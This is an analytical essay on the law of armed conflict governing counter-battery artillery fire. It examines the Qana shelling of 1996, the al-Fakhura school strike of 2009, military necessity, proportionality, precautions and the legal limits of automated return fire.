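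The army never published the inquiry's report. Human Rights Watch objected that Kalifi, as deputy head of the ground forces, had a conflict of interest. Tutu and Chinkin asked for the report several times without success, and objected to the apparent reasoning that a technical malfunction leaves nobody responsible. They concluded only that the shelling might have been a war crime. Israel had suspended artillery fire on Gaza after the attack, and when fighting escalated in May 2007, the army relied on more precise air-launched missiles.

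### Qana, 18 April 1996

The shelling of Qana, a village in southern Lebanon, began with a radar detection and came within minutes of the fire it answered. In *Letter dated 7 May 1996 from the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali (1996) sent the Security Council an investigation by his military adviser, Major General Franklin van Kappen, along with Israel's reply. The letter gives an unusually detailed account of how a review before firing can fail.

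Hezbollah fighters had set up a 120 mm mortar about 220 metres from the centre of a UN peacekeeping compound where more than 800 Lebanese civilians were sheltering from Israeli bombardment. When a peacekeeper had tried to stop a rocket launch three days earlier, a fighter had shot him in the chest. Nobody from the UN force removed the mortar. When it fired five to eight rounds, the Fijian soldiers in the compound expected return fire and began moving civilians into shelters.

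The Israeli officers said the rounds were landing as close as 40 metres to one of their patrols, which asked for help.

1. At 1.52 p.m. a locating radar fixed the mortar's position. It fixed a second target, a rocket site, at 1.58.
2. The data went automatically to Northern Command, the regional headquarters, and to an artillery battalion.
3. The battalion checked the targets on a map, saw that one was 200 to 300 metres from the UN position, and asked Northern Command for instructions.
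4. Northern Command checked again and gave permission. Officers of some seniority took part.
5. At 2.07 four guns began firing 38 shells at the mortar.

About 100 people died in the compound. The radar had sent its data automatically, but people considered the strike, asked about the relevant danger, and approved it, so this was not an automatic counter-attack.

Brigadier General Dan Harel, Israel's director of artillery, later told the UN that the check contained two mistakes. A pin on the map marked the compound about 100 metres north of its true position, and whoever calculated the distance had treated the compound as a single point rather than an area. The officers therefore thought its edge was about 350 metres from the mortar, when it was 180. By the radii quoted for Gaza, 350 metres is just outside the greatest casualty radius of a 155 mm shell, and 180 is well inside it. The Israeli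 officers also said they did not know that civilians had taken refuge there.

The check would also have failed for another reason. Ha'aretz reported in 2006 that Israeli artillery in Lebanon had kept its fire one kilometre from the outskirts of villages. The mortar at Qana stood close to a group of houses, so if that rule applied in 1996, the army must have made an exception for a patrol under fire.

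#### Whether the compound was a mistake

The map error explains why officers allowed the battery to fire at the mortar, but not why so many shells hit the compound. Israel first said that a few had overshot. Van Kappen's team found 36 impacts around Qana, in two main groups about 140 metres apart. One group, of 17 shells, landed on the houses near the mortar. In the other, 13 shells burst in or directly above the compound and four burst very close to it.

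Ordinary scatter is an unlikely cause of the pattern. Even with a poor shell CEP of 100 metres, only about four of 38 shells would land more than 180 metres from the mortar, and they would land in every direction. A wrong coordinate cannot easily explain the pattern either, because it would have shifted all the shells together.

The fuses add to the doubt. The Israeli officers said the crews had mixed impact and proximity fuses at random. Near the mortar, the investigators identified 16 shells with impact fuses and one with a proximity fuse. In and around the compound, they found evidence of eight with impact fuses and nine with proximity fuses. If the two kinds had fallen at random across these 34 shells, there would be so few proximity fuses near the mortar only about three times in a thousand. The count is uncertain, though, because the clean-up after the shelling destroyed evidence.

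Israel's reply corrected some of its first account. Harel said the battery had used two proximity fuses for every impact fuse, the reverse of what officers had told van Kappen. He could not explain the two groups of impacts, or why a second battery, which fired 40 shells at the rocket site with correct data, had missed it completely. His aerial photograph showed seven impacts about 150 metres west of the site. He maintained that the army had strict orders not to target the UN, and that technical faults, procedural mistakes and chance had together caused the deaths.

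Van Kappen still thought gross technical or procedural errors were unlikely to be the cause, though he could not rule them out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Disputes Israel on Shelling*, Ehud Barak, Israel's foreign minister, reportedly called the finding "absurd". The evidence makes a simple overshoot hard to believe, and witnesses noticed the fire shift from the mortar towards the compound. But the evidence does not show who might have shifted the fire, or whether they knew what they were firing at.

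The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could have been watching. Israeli officers at first denied that any aircraft had been over Qana. Van Kappen then obtained a video, filmed during the latter part of the shelling, showing a helicopter and a drone of a type that could send live pictures. Harel replied that the drone had been elsewhere and had left for Qana only at 2.18, a minute after the last gun stopped firing. He added that such drones have a narrow field of view, so one could be nearby without seeing the compound.

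## Military necessity: whether the launch point is still a lawful target

An officer who wants to shell the yard has to establish that there is a lawful target in it before weighing the danger to the neighbours. The natural argument for firing is that the mortar fired from there, may fire again, and has to be stopped. This argument relies on necessity, which has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech.

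### What military necessity allows

Military necessity is the principle that armed forces may take the measures they need to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law of armed conflict prohibits them. In *King of Battle, your counsel is calling*, DePaul, a U.S. Army lawyer who advised an artillery brigade, takes this definition from the Pentagon's law of war manual.

The condition at the end of the definition means necessity cannot excuse breaking a rule. The rules already allow for military need, for example by letting an army attack a house that enemy fighters are using. A commander cannot invoke the same need again to attack a house that nobody is using. The need to stop a mortar can therefore justify shelling the mortar, but not shelling whatever is at its last known position.

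Military necessity doesn't limit a commander to the least force that would work. DePaul calls the opposite reading a mistake that would prolong wars and increase suffering. A battery may fire ten shells at a mortar when five might have been enough, as long as it obeys the rules that protect civilians.

### Necessity in self-defence

Another kind of necessity limits whether a state may use force against another state in self-defence, and how much. DePaul describes the permitted force as what is necessary, in its nature, duration and scope, to respond decisively. This limit can protect enemy soldiers too, whereas proportionality in the law of armed conflict covers only harm to civilians and others who are not fighting, such as medics.

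In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American drone. President Donald Trump decided against striking Iranian radars and air defences because the strike would have killed 150 people, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States instead carried out a cyber-attack on Iranian missile launch systems. News reports did not make clear whether any of the 150 were civilians. DePaul points out that if they were, their deaths might have been excessive under the law of armed conflict. If they were soldiers who had taken part in shooting down the drone, that rule would not have protected them, but killing them might still have been more than self-defence required.

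Return fire across a border must be aimed at a military objective and be necessary for self-defence. Suppose the shell that hit the Turkish town of Akçakale in 2012 was a stray from the Syrian army, and Syria had apologised. The mortar would still have been a military objective, but Turkey might not have needed to destroy it to protect itself. A state that is entitled to defend itself still may not shell an empty house.

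Whether self-defence requires a reply depends on who fired and whether another attack is likely. Radar cannot establish either, and a government usually makes the decision rather than a battery commander. Once two armies are at war, officers at the guns mainly consider whether the particular target is lawful.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for attacking an object, and the object has to meet both.

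1. It makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

In *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current*, Dinstein defines an object's nature as its intrinsic character, such as that of a gun. Its use is what the enemy is doing with it now, and its purpose is what the enemy intends to do with it. Location can make a piece of land a target in itself. He takes a "definite" advantage to be concrete and perceptible rather than speculative. The advantage must also be military, so pressure on the other side's negotiators does not count.

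The definition is also used outside the Protocol. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a legal reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that treaties on conflicts with armed groups use an identical definition and that some states that have not joined the Protocol accept it as customary law. Human Rights Watch records that Israel, which has not joined, called the definition authoritative at a diplomatic conference in 1999.

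The phrase "at the time" is crucial for counter-fire because a strike's lawfulness depends on what the officer can reasonably expect to be at the launch point when the shells land. In the ICRC's reading, an object stops being a military objective once its destruction no longer offers a definite advantage, and attacking it is then prohibited. Dinstein gives the example of a church, which becomes a target if snipers use its steeple. A radar track shows that a weapon was at the launch point when it fired. This is strong evidence that the weapon is still there a few seconds later, but much weaker evidence half an hour later.

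The law generally judges commanders on what they could reasonably conclude from the information they had. An officer who had good reason to think the mortar was still in the yard has not necessarily broken the rule if it was gone. In an automatic counter-attack, nobody reaches a conclusion about this particular yard. If the attack begins when the system is activated, as the ICRC argues, the officer has to reach one before the mortar has fired.

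### A launcher that is still firing

A mortar or rocket launcher is a military objective by nature, and Dinstein lists weapon systems and artillery among such objects. Destroying one that is firing offers a clear military advantage because it prevents further rounds. The deciding fact is whether it is still firing, which radar can detect because each new round produces a new track. A mortar in a schoolyard is still a lawful target, though attacking it there may be disproportionate.

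The best case for automation is that automatic counter-fire at a mortar seems to fit a restriction the ICRC wants in a treaty. The treaty would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, because the status of such objects is more stable than that of others and they are easier to recognise.

The system reacts to a shell in the air without detecting the mortar itself. The mortar remains a military objective wherever the crew takes it, but the launch point may no longer contain one. An officer has a better case for firing after the mortar's sixth round in two minutes than after a single round followed by silence. If the radar has reported a false target, there may never have been a military objective there.

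### A launcher left behind

Dinstein argues that deserted barracks remain a military objective by nature, and the same reasoning would cover a deserted launcher, which is still a weapon without its crew. The ICRC is stricter, because it requires a definite advantage from destroying any object, including a weapon. The difference matters when the launcher is, say, a burnt-out metal rail that nobody would reuse. Both views allow an attack on a launcher that has loaded tubes or that the group is likely to collect.

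Whether the launch point is still a lawful target depends on whether the launcher is still there and whether the enemy can use it again. Radar cannot establish either unless the launcher fires again. A camera with a clear view can show the launcher, and perhaps the loaded tubes, but it may not show whether the rail is damaged or whether anyone plans to come back for it.

### An empty field used once

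Once the launcher has gone, only the land is left, and a field does not become a military objective by nature because a launcher stood in it for three minutes. Dinstein's list of such objectives includes "missile launching sites", but the list covers things with an inherent military character, such as a site built for launching missiles.

The field's military use ended when the crew left. Similarly, the ICRC says that a civilian vehicle an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a target only while the army is using it that way. The field could still be a target because of its location, or because of its purpose if the enemy intends to use it again.

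An attacker who relies on a site's purpose needs evidence of how the enemy intends to use it. Dinstein rejects worst-case guesses and cites the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy as a warning. The Allies bombed it in 1944, partly because they wrongly assumed that no army could have resisted using such a good observation point.

A single launch is poor evidence that the enemy will return to the same site. If an armed group picks one of 100 fields at random for each launch, the chance that its next launch comes from yesterday's field is 1%. If it has used the same grove for ten of its last twenty launches, the chance that it will use the grove next may be closer to 50%. A radar's log can reveal such a pattern, but only after many launches and with someone to interpret it, and the pattern does not show when the crew will be back.

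### A house with a launch point in its yard

A launcher in the yard is a target even if the house beside it is not. The attacker then has to weigh harm to the house under the proportionality rule. If the launcher has gone, an attack on the house or yard needs some other justification.

Article 52(3) makes it harder to find that a launch point is still a lawful target. If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. According to Dinstein, a proposal to exempt objects in the zone where opposing forces are in contact from this presumption failed in a vote when states were drafting the Protocol. The presumption therefore also applies in the middle of a battle.

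Dinstein adds that evidence can rebut the presumption, and that often there is no doubt in the first place. Soldiers under fire from a sniper in a minaret know that the enemy is using the minaret. It is unclear how much doubt triggers the rule.

A rocket launched from a yard is weaker evidence that fighters are using the house than the sniper's fire is that they are using the minaret. The rocket crew may never have gone inside, and the residents may have wanted them to leave. Residents of the Nada Apartments in Gaza told Human Rights Watch that they had prevented fighters from launching a rocket nearby the evening before shells first hit the complex.

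The deciding fact is whether fighters are using the house itself, for example to store rockets or hide the crew. Radar cannot show this, and with a CEP of 50 metres it probably cannot identify the right yard. A camera might show people carrying a launcher indoors, if it was pointed at the house at the time. A suspicion that fighters will use the house later is not enough to justify attacking it. Dinstein says that intelligence about a plan to store munitions in a school does not justify attacking the school before the munitions are there.

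The doubt rule in Article 52(3) also conflicts with a system that fires unless someone stops it. If an officer has a launch point beside a house and no evidence of what is there now, the rule requires the officer to treat the house as civilian, but the system lets the strike go ahead.

### The Israeli argument for shelling used sites

The Israeli army defended a much broader view of launch points when it was shelling Gaza. In an October 2006 letter to Human Rights Watch, it argued that a used site was a legitimate target even when nobody was launching from it, since it "may because of its location, be again used to launch rockets". The army said the shelling was meant to disrupt launch crews and keep them out of those areas. Major General Meir Kalifi said the targets included past launch sites and places that "substantiated intelligence" linked to occasional launches.

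Army officers described the shelling's purpose differently. In June 2006 General Aviv Kochavi, a commander in the south, said it could stop or distract launch crews, push them away from the border, and convey a message that Israel would fire artillery for as long as the rockets continued. "You can call it deterrence," he said of the message. Later that month Mandelblit, the army's chief lawyer, told Human Rights Watch that "deterrence is not our policy" and that the army needed information about a site before shelling it.

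Stopping a crew from using a particular grove is a military advantage gained by attacking that grove. Shelling any field would convey Kochavi's message equally well, so the message is no legal basis for treating one field as a military objective and not the next.

Armies may lawfully attack land to deny it to the enemy, a tactic called area denial. *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, the Red Cross's detailed guide to the treaties by Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, accepts this only for "limited areas and not vast stretches of territory". The passage, which Human Rights Watch quotes, refers mainly to narrow passages, bridgeheads, hills and mountain passes. Dinstein likewise says a piece of land must have some distinctive feature that makes it a military objective. The commentary does not bind states, but without such a limit an army could treat almost any land as a target.

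The army's argument is strongest for a site that rocket crews keep using, especially if trees hide them and an Israeli town is within range. Land near the border had some military value because rockets fired from close by were more likely to hit a town. Human Rights Watch accepts that pushing the crews back was the only real way to reduce that danger.

But the same reasoning would cover nearly any open space within range, since a crew that needs only a patch of ground and a few minutes "may" use any of them. The argument is then based on possible use rather than on a distinctive feature of the site or an established intention to use it. Human Rights Watch documented strikes from the coast of northern Gaza to eastern Beit Hanoun, though it could not confirm that they formed a pattern of overly broad area denial.

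Farmers grew tomatoes, strawberries and other crops on much of this land, and shelling that kept rocket crews away also kept the farmers away. Hosam al-Adar, a 29-year-old farmer, stayed off his fields for three months and returned to find his greenhouse destroyed. Palestinian officials said they had identified at least 40 unexploded shells in the ground in northern Gaza.

Israel later narrowed the policy. In December 2006, after a rocket injured two Israeli boys, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert reportedly told the army to strike before, during or after launches, but not to shell open areas near the border to deter crews from entering them.

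### Whether the shelling reduced rocket fire

The army's officers disagreed about whether the shelling worked. Lieutenant Colonel Noam Neuman, an army lawyer, called it "a very effective tool" because frightened crews aimed less accurately. He said rocket attacks had increased when the army stopped shelling for two days in May 2006. Mandelblit also thought accuracy was the right measure, but admitted that it was hard to find out what had happened in strikes on rocket sites. Brigadier General Moshe Tamir, who commanded the division facing Gaza, argued that artillery did not help reduce rocket attacks, and even Kochavi said it was "not the best solution".

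The rocket counts support Tamir's view on the number of attacks, though not decisively. From April 2006, when the army reportedly cut its safety distance, it fired about ten times as many shells a month as in the earlier period. According to UN data cited by Human Rights Watch, the number of rockets did not change appreciably after the cut. In June the army shelled less and the number of rockets rose, which fits Neuman's view, but in July both shelling and rockets increased. Monthly totals cannot show whether shelling reduced rocket fire, because the army often fired in response to rockets, so a month with more rockets could also have more shelling whether or not the shelling worked.

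Neuman's two-day pause is weak evidence, because rocket fire varied widely from day to day anyway. The army's letters to Human Rights Watch list 13 rockets from northern Gaza on 4 January 2006 and three the next day.

The shelling may still have made the rockets less accurate, which a count of launches would not show. The army could have tested this by comparing how far from towns rockets landed when it was shelling and when it was not. Neuman said the army had "lots of statistics", but Human Rights Watch's account includes none that would show whether the shelling had this effect.

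A commander must have more than a hope of gaining an advantage from a strike, but does not have to prove beforehand that it will succeed. A general belief that shelling makes crews nervous is weak support for attacking a particular field. Recent evidence that a crew is using that field, or is on its way there, would be much stronger support.

### Fire that hits nobody

Many artillery officers would object that this puts too much weight on hitting something. Shells that land near a mortar crew can make them take cover, rush their aim or leave early. If the crew fires fewer rounds, there are fewer that could kill soldiers at the base. The U.S. Army includes suppression in its definition of counter-fire for this reason.

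This view is compatible with the law. "Neutralising" an object under Article 52(2) means denying the enemy its use without destroying it. Dinstein counts the security of the attacker's own forces as a military advantage. He also reports a dominant position that the attacker may consider the advantage of an attack as a whole. Under that position, an air raid that achieves nothing by itself may be justified if it misleads the enemy about where the main attack will come.

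The objection is right when the crew is still there. A battery can lawfully fire at a mortar to make its crew take cover, even if a direct hit is unlikely. But shells cannot suppress or hurry a crew that has already left, including one that set a timer to fire later. The only remaining benefit is to discourage whoever might come next, so the limits on area denial apply again. An army cannot avoid those limits by treating months of shelling as one attack, because Dinstein describes an "attack as a whole" as a finite event, distinct from the war.

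Suppression can make an attack on a military objective worthwhile, but it cannot turn a civilian object into one. If the crew has left a family's yard and nothing else makes the yard a military objective, the battery is shelling a civilian object, even if the attack deters the next crew from using it.

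## Proportionality and precautions: weighing the harm to civilians

If the mortar is still in the yard, the battery has a lawful target, but the law may forbid the strike anyway. Someone has to judge whether the likely harm to the neighbours is excessive compared with what the strike would achieve, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. These are separate duties, so a strike whose harm is not excessive can still be unlawful if the attacker skipped a check that would have spared civilians.

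### The rule and its parts

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching one that fails this test. It also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

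"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what is foreseen before an attack, so the proportionality test applies to what the officer could foresee before firing. A strike is not disproportionate merely because it kills ten people whom nobody could have known about, and a strike may have been unlawful even if it hurts nobody.

The ICRC interprets expected harm to include indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, with no limit of time or distance. If a shell is likely to cut the water main that supplies a clinic, harm to the patients counts as well as harm to the people in the yard.

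The military advantage has to be substantial and relatively close, so a speculative one does not count. In counter-fire, the advantage is mainly that the mortar can no longer fire. The ICRC adds that when strikes are unrelated, each one's own advantage must justify it. If a battery shells eight unconnected launch points in a day, a great success at one does not justify killing a family at another.

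The treaty does not define "excessive". The word describes a comparison, so no number of deaths is excessive or acceptable by itself.

The usual standard is that of a reasonable commander. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, of crimes during the siege of Sarajevo. Its judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making sensible use of the available information. An officer who could have looked at a live picture of the yard and chose not to can't rely on this standard as a defense.

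### Two sides with no common unit

The comparison is hard because military advantage and civilian lives have no shared measure. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal listed the questions that remain open, and the United Nations (2009) quotes them in the report of its fact-finding mission on the Gaza war of 2008–09:

- how much weight to give the military advantage, and how much the harm to civilians;
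- what to include in each total;
- over what period and area to measure;
- how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops in order to spare civilians.

The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian harm against military advantage differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

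Armies use collateral damage estimates, which are forecasts of the civilian harm from a planned strike, to calculate one side of the comparison. In simplified form:

expected deaths = sum, over each place, of (people there × chance that each is killed)

Suppose a mortar has fired from a courtyard. A counter-attack would give each of the six people in the nearest house a 10% chance of being killed, and each of the 20 people in homes farther away a 2% chance. The expected number of deaths is 6 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.

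Weapon tests can provide the probabilities, but the number of people present has to come from another source. If 12 relatives have taken shelter in the nearest house, the expected death toll rises to 2.2, even though the weapon is the same. The average also doesn't show how much the death toll varies between strikes. An expected death toll of 1 can mean that most strikes kill nobody and a few kill ten people.

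An estimate of civilian harm also leaves out anything the people making it don't know about. Early in the Gaza war, Israeli aircraft bombed a police station in Deir al-Balah, allegedly killing six civilians, five of them at a nearby vegetable market. According to the Israeli government's *Gaza Operation Investigations* (2010), nobody had reported the market to the army, so it was not on the maps of sensitive sites, and the planners had not noticed it in aerial photographs. The army's chief lawyer, the Military Advocate General, later recommended adding places like open markets to the list of sensitive sites.

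Even with a perfect estimate showing that a strike is likely to kill one resident, the officer would still have to judge whether destroying the mortar is worth that.

### The mortar in the courtyard

The advantage is uncertain too, because the mortar may have left:

expected advantage = chance that the mortar is still there × advantage of destroying it

Suppose that destroying the mortar would save two soldiers on average, and that the strike would kill one resident on average.

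| Chance that the mortar is still there | Soldiers saved, on average | Residents killed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

When the chance that the mortar is still there falls to 0.2, the expected military advantage of the strike falls to a fifth of what it would be if the mortar were certain to be there. The expected harm to residents does not fall, because the shells burst among the same homes either way. It may even rise, because people who hid while the mortar was firing may come out once it has gone.

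The law gives no formula for weighing these numbers, and no treaty sets a ratio of soldiers to civilians or a minimum probability for firing. A low probability also raises the earlier doubt about whether the courtyard is still a military objective. The arithmetic is useful because it shows that the balance changes with time, so an officer who judged the strike acceptable when the last round was fired has to judge it again three minutes later.

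If the mortar is still firing and is hitting a hospital, each minute of delay may kill patients. Lawyers can argue about whether saving patients is a *military* advantage, but silencing an enemy weapon that is firing is one, whoever is under fire. The case for firing back at once is therefore much stronger, though the residents of the courtyard are in as much danger as before and their lives count for no less.

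If the rounds are landing in an empty field, the officer has time. The crew may be correcting its aim, so the next round could hit the base, but for now nobody is being hurt. An expected death in the courtyard would be hard to justify when watching for a few minutes might show whether the mortar threatens anyone.

### What a commander can do before firing

Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, even for a strike that passes the proportionality test. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

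In the courtyard case, the most useful precaution is often to check with a camera that the mortar is still there. Suppose there are 100 cases, each with a 0.2 chance that it is. If the battery fires every time, it hits 20 mortars, saves 40 soldiers and kills 100 residents, on the same assumptions as before. If a drone checks first and four of the 20 crews get away during the check, the battery fires 16 times, saves 32 soldiers and kills 16 residents. With the check, 84 fewer residents die, but eight more soldiers do, plus any others whom the mortars kill during the delay.

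The duty to check lasts until the weapon is released. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. On 3 January 2009 an Israeli missile struck the entrance of the al-Maqadmah mosque in northern Gaza, killing 15 people by the UN mission's count. Israel said it had aimed at two militants standing outside. Its inquiry found that, after his superiors had approved the strike but just before it happened, a captain learned that the building might be a mosque. He did not tell them, and the army severely reprimanded him.

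Using a smaller or more accurate weapon can reduce the harm to civilians, if one is within reach and the coordinates of the launch point are correct. Officers may have to choose between firing now with the weapon they have and waiting for a better one.

Article 57 requires an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit one. Before bombing a weapons workshop under a block of flats in the Bureij area of Gaza, Israel telephoned the residents and then fired light weapons as a second warning. According to the Israeli government's *The Operation in Gaza* (2009), the residents got out unhurt, but debris injured people at a UN health centre across the street. Unlike a workshop, a mortar can be moved, so a warning may stop the fire but also lets the crew leave with the mortar and use it again.

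A warning also has to give people information they can act on. Staff at al-Wafa, a hospital in Gaza City, received about four recorded telephone messages a day, but none specified that the hospital would be attacked, or when. Shells hit the hospital, and the UN mission did not accept the messages as effective warnings.

Soldiers who can move into shelters, or who have an interception system overhead, can safely spend longer checking before they fire back than a patrol in the open can. Nobody has settled the committee's last question, which was how much risk soldiers must accept for the sake of civilians. But cover makes waiting less dangerous, so other precautions become more feasible.

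**Call off the strike.** If the drone shows children in the courtyard and no mortar, the officer must stop.

An army still has these duties when it uses a system too fast for anyone to check. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a battery could have waited a minute for someone to check the target, the army cannot justify skipping that check by pointing to the speed of its software.

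### When the enemy fires from among civilians

The mortar crew also has legal duties. Article 51(7) of the Protocol forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, so a crew that picks a courtyard because families live around it breaks the law. Article 58 also requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

Firing from a town is not always a violation, because armies sometimes have to fight where people live. The summary of the United Nations' *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* on Gaza acknowledges that fighting in a built-up area is not unlawful in itself. But the mission concluded that Palestinian groups had unnecessarily exposed civilians to danger where they launched attacks close to civilian or protected buildings. It found no evidence that the groups had forced people to stay near the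 launch points.

Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Under Article 50(3), a population remains civilian even if some fighters are among it.

Many soldiers find this unfair because it seems to reward the side that hides behind families. They have a point, since a crew in a courtyard is safer from artillery than one in a field, and it gains that safety by endangering other people. But the law does not make the crew immune, because the battery may still fire if it meets both duties. The alternative would be to give less weight to harm to the neighbours because of what the crew did, although the neighbours may have had no say in it.

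### Al-Fakhura Street, 6 January 2009

Israeli ground forces entered Gaza on 3 January 2009. Two days later UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, opened a school on al-Fakhura Street in the Jabaliyah refugee camp as a shelter. It held 1,368 people, most of whom had fled areas the army had entered. Guards searched all arrivals for weapons. UNRWA told the UN mission that the Israeli army knew about the shelter.

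At about 4 p.m. on 6 January, at least four Israeli mortar bombs landed near the school within about two minutes. The street was busier than usual because people were visiting relatives in the shelter or arriving with their belongings on donkey carts. Muhammed Abu Askar, a Hamas official who denied any armed role, was there and estimated the crowd at 150.

One bomb fell in a courtyard where most of the al-Deeb family had gathered, immediately killing nine of them and fatally wounding two. Four of the dead were women and four were girls. The other three bombs hit the street, killing at least 24 people and injuring as many as 40. That makes at least 35 deaths, and other reports put the total at 42 or 43. No bomb hit the school, but the blasts injured up to nine people there.

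#### How Israel says it chose the target

In its July 2009 account, the Israeli government said that an army unit had come under fire from 120 mm mortars about 3.5 kilometres away, at a point 80 metres west of the school. One round came every few minutes for almost an hour, and similar fire had wounded 30 soldiers the day before.

1. Soldiers detected the source of the fire, and the army sent a scouting unit to confirm it.
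2. About 50 minutes after the first round, two independent sources agreed on the location.
3. The force checked that the target was at least 50 metres from the school.
4. Five to ten minutes after the confirmation, with the enemy still firing, it fired four 120 mm mortar bombs.

Israel said that its return fire killed five Hamas fighters and ended the attack. In 2010 the Israeli government reported that the Military Advocate General had reviewed the incident and found that the commander knew the mortar was in a populated area near a UN school and delayed the return fire to take precautions.

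On this account, the case for firing was much better than in the courtyard example. The enemy mortar was still in action, and people verified the launch point and considered the school before deciding to fire. This was a commander's review, and a slow one for counter-fire.

#### What the two sides dispute

Israel's account had changed several times. On the day of the attack, the army said the mortar fire had come from inside the school and named two dead Hamas operatives, Imad and Hassan Abu Askar. In February an Israeli colonel, Moshe Levi, said the dead were nine operatives and three non-combatants. In April the army said the enemy mortar had been 80 metres from the school. The government first described an hour of shelling and a 50-minute check in July.

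The United Nations mission found that Imad Abu Askar was 13. He died with his brother Khaled, 19, and their uncle. The mission could find no one called Hassan. It also noted that the army had telephoned the boys' father, Muhammed, at about 1.45 that morning to warn him that it was about to bomb his house. About 40 relatives got out before the missile struck. The mission thought it extremely doubtful that the army would have helped a wanted rocket operative to escape. Levi's count could not have been right either, because the al-Deeb family alone lost eight women and girls.

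These errors damage Israel's credibility about who died, but they do not show that nobody was firing from the area. None of the nine witnesses the mission asked had heard outgoing fire, although the Associated Press and a British television correspondent both quoted residents who said militants had been firing nearby. The mission did not believe the story of the hour-long barrage, but accepted that some firing might have prompted the Israeli attack.

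#### Opposite conclusions from the same test

The UN mission and the Military Advocate General both asked what a reasonable commander would have done.

| Issue | United Nations mission, 2009 | Military Advocate General, per the Israeli government, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Stopping alleged fire that endangered soldiers | Stopping a clear and immediate threat to soldiers |
| The 50 minutes | Ample time to find a safer weapon | The cost of careful checks, with soldiers under fire |
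| The weapon | Reckless, because mortars strike an area | The most precise one available; the unit had no air support |
| Expected civilian harm | Unacceptable in a street full of people | Not excessive |
| Conclusion | Breach of the duties on precautions and proportionality, and of the right to life | No violation |

The mission's argument about the weapon is less certain. The mission found it hard to believe that helicopters or jets could not have arrived within 50 minutes, but it had no Israeli records to check this against. A separate UN board of inquiry thought a precisely targeted missile would have carried the least risk. In the passage the Israeli government quotes, the board admitted that it could not tell whether one had been available.

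The impacts are evidence against the Israeli view that the bombs would land close together. The mission measured the spread of the four craters at about 105 metres. If the crew aimed all four bombs at one point, at least one of them missed it by more than 50 metres, wherever that point was. The 50-metre margin was therefore too small to keep a bomb off the school. Israel treated the fact that no bomb hit the school as proof of care, but luck may have mattered as much.

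The mission's case on proportionality is stronger, because it holds even if Israel's version of the enemy fire is true. The army measured the distance from the target to the school, but most of the people it killed were in the street or in the al-Deebs' courtyard. The army had spent 50 minutes confirming where the mortar was, yet neither Israeli report describes anyone checking how many people were outside. Neither report mentions a warning, which might have moved people indoors but might also have alerted the mortar crew.

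#### Later criticism of the UN report

The mission was led by Richard Goldstone, a South African judge. He told The Forward in October 2009, "If this was a court of law, there would have been nothing proven" (*Goldstone*). He called the report a road map for proper investigations. Its summary says it does not claim to meet the criminal standard of proof, but The Forward noted that many of its legal conclusions lack this caution. Avi Bell, an Israeli law professor, objected to the report's reliance on witnesses who lived under Hamas rule and were hostile to Israel. Israel made this problem worse by refusing to cooperate, so the mission could not hear from the officers involved.

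At al-Fakhura, Bell's objection applies mainly to the size of the crowd and to whether Hamas was firing. The mission inspected the craters itself, and Israel accepts that its bombs landed there and killed civilians.

In April 2011 Goldstone wrote in the Washington Post that Israeli investigations indicated that the army had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy. The other three members of the mission stood by the report. His change of mind has little effect on the al-Fakhura finding, because the mission had accused the commander of accepting too much harm to civilians there and had not accused the army of aiming at them.

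In *Israel Report Attempts to Cover up Widespread and Systematic Commission* (2010), the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights rejected the Israeli government's update on its investigation, calling the update proof that Israel had failed to investigate genuinely. The update reports some penalties in other cases, including those of a brigadier general and a colonel disciplined for approving explosive shells inside the safety distances for urban areas. The Military Advocate General punished nobody over al-Fakhura, but he recommended stricter orders on using mortars in populated areas, and the chief of staff told his officers to draft them.

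Neither Israeli report gives the number of civilian deaths the commander expected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commander misjudged if the harm to people in the street was proportionate, or never considered that harm.

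## What a commander's review costs and how well it works

Skipping a commander's review gets shells to the launch point sooner, but this matters only if the mortar would have left or gone on firing during the minutes the review takes. The review is worth the delay only if the commander can recognise a strike that should not go ahead.

### How long return fire takes

*Russia’s Artillery War in Ukraine*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that earlier in the war Russian forces could complete a return strike in three minutes when everything worked, while other strikes took 30 minutes. It also reports that a 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 kilometres. Together with the tracking times in the U.S. Army manual, these figures give a rough estimate of how long a fast reply takes.

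| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Radar tracks the projectile | 3 to 8 seconds |
| Processing, clearance, loading and aiming | About 100 seconds |
| Shell flies 25 kilometres | 75 seconds |
| Total | About 180 seconds |

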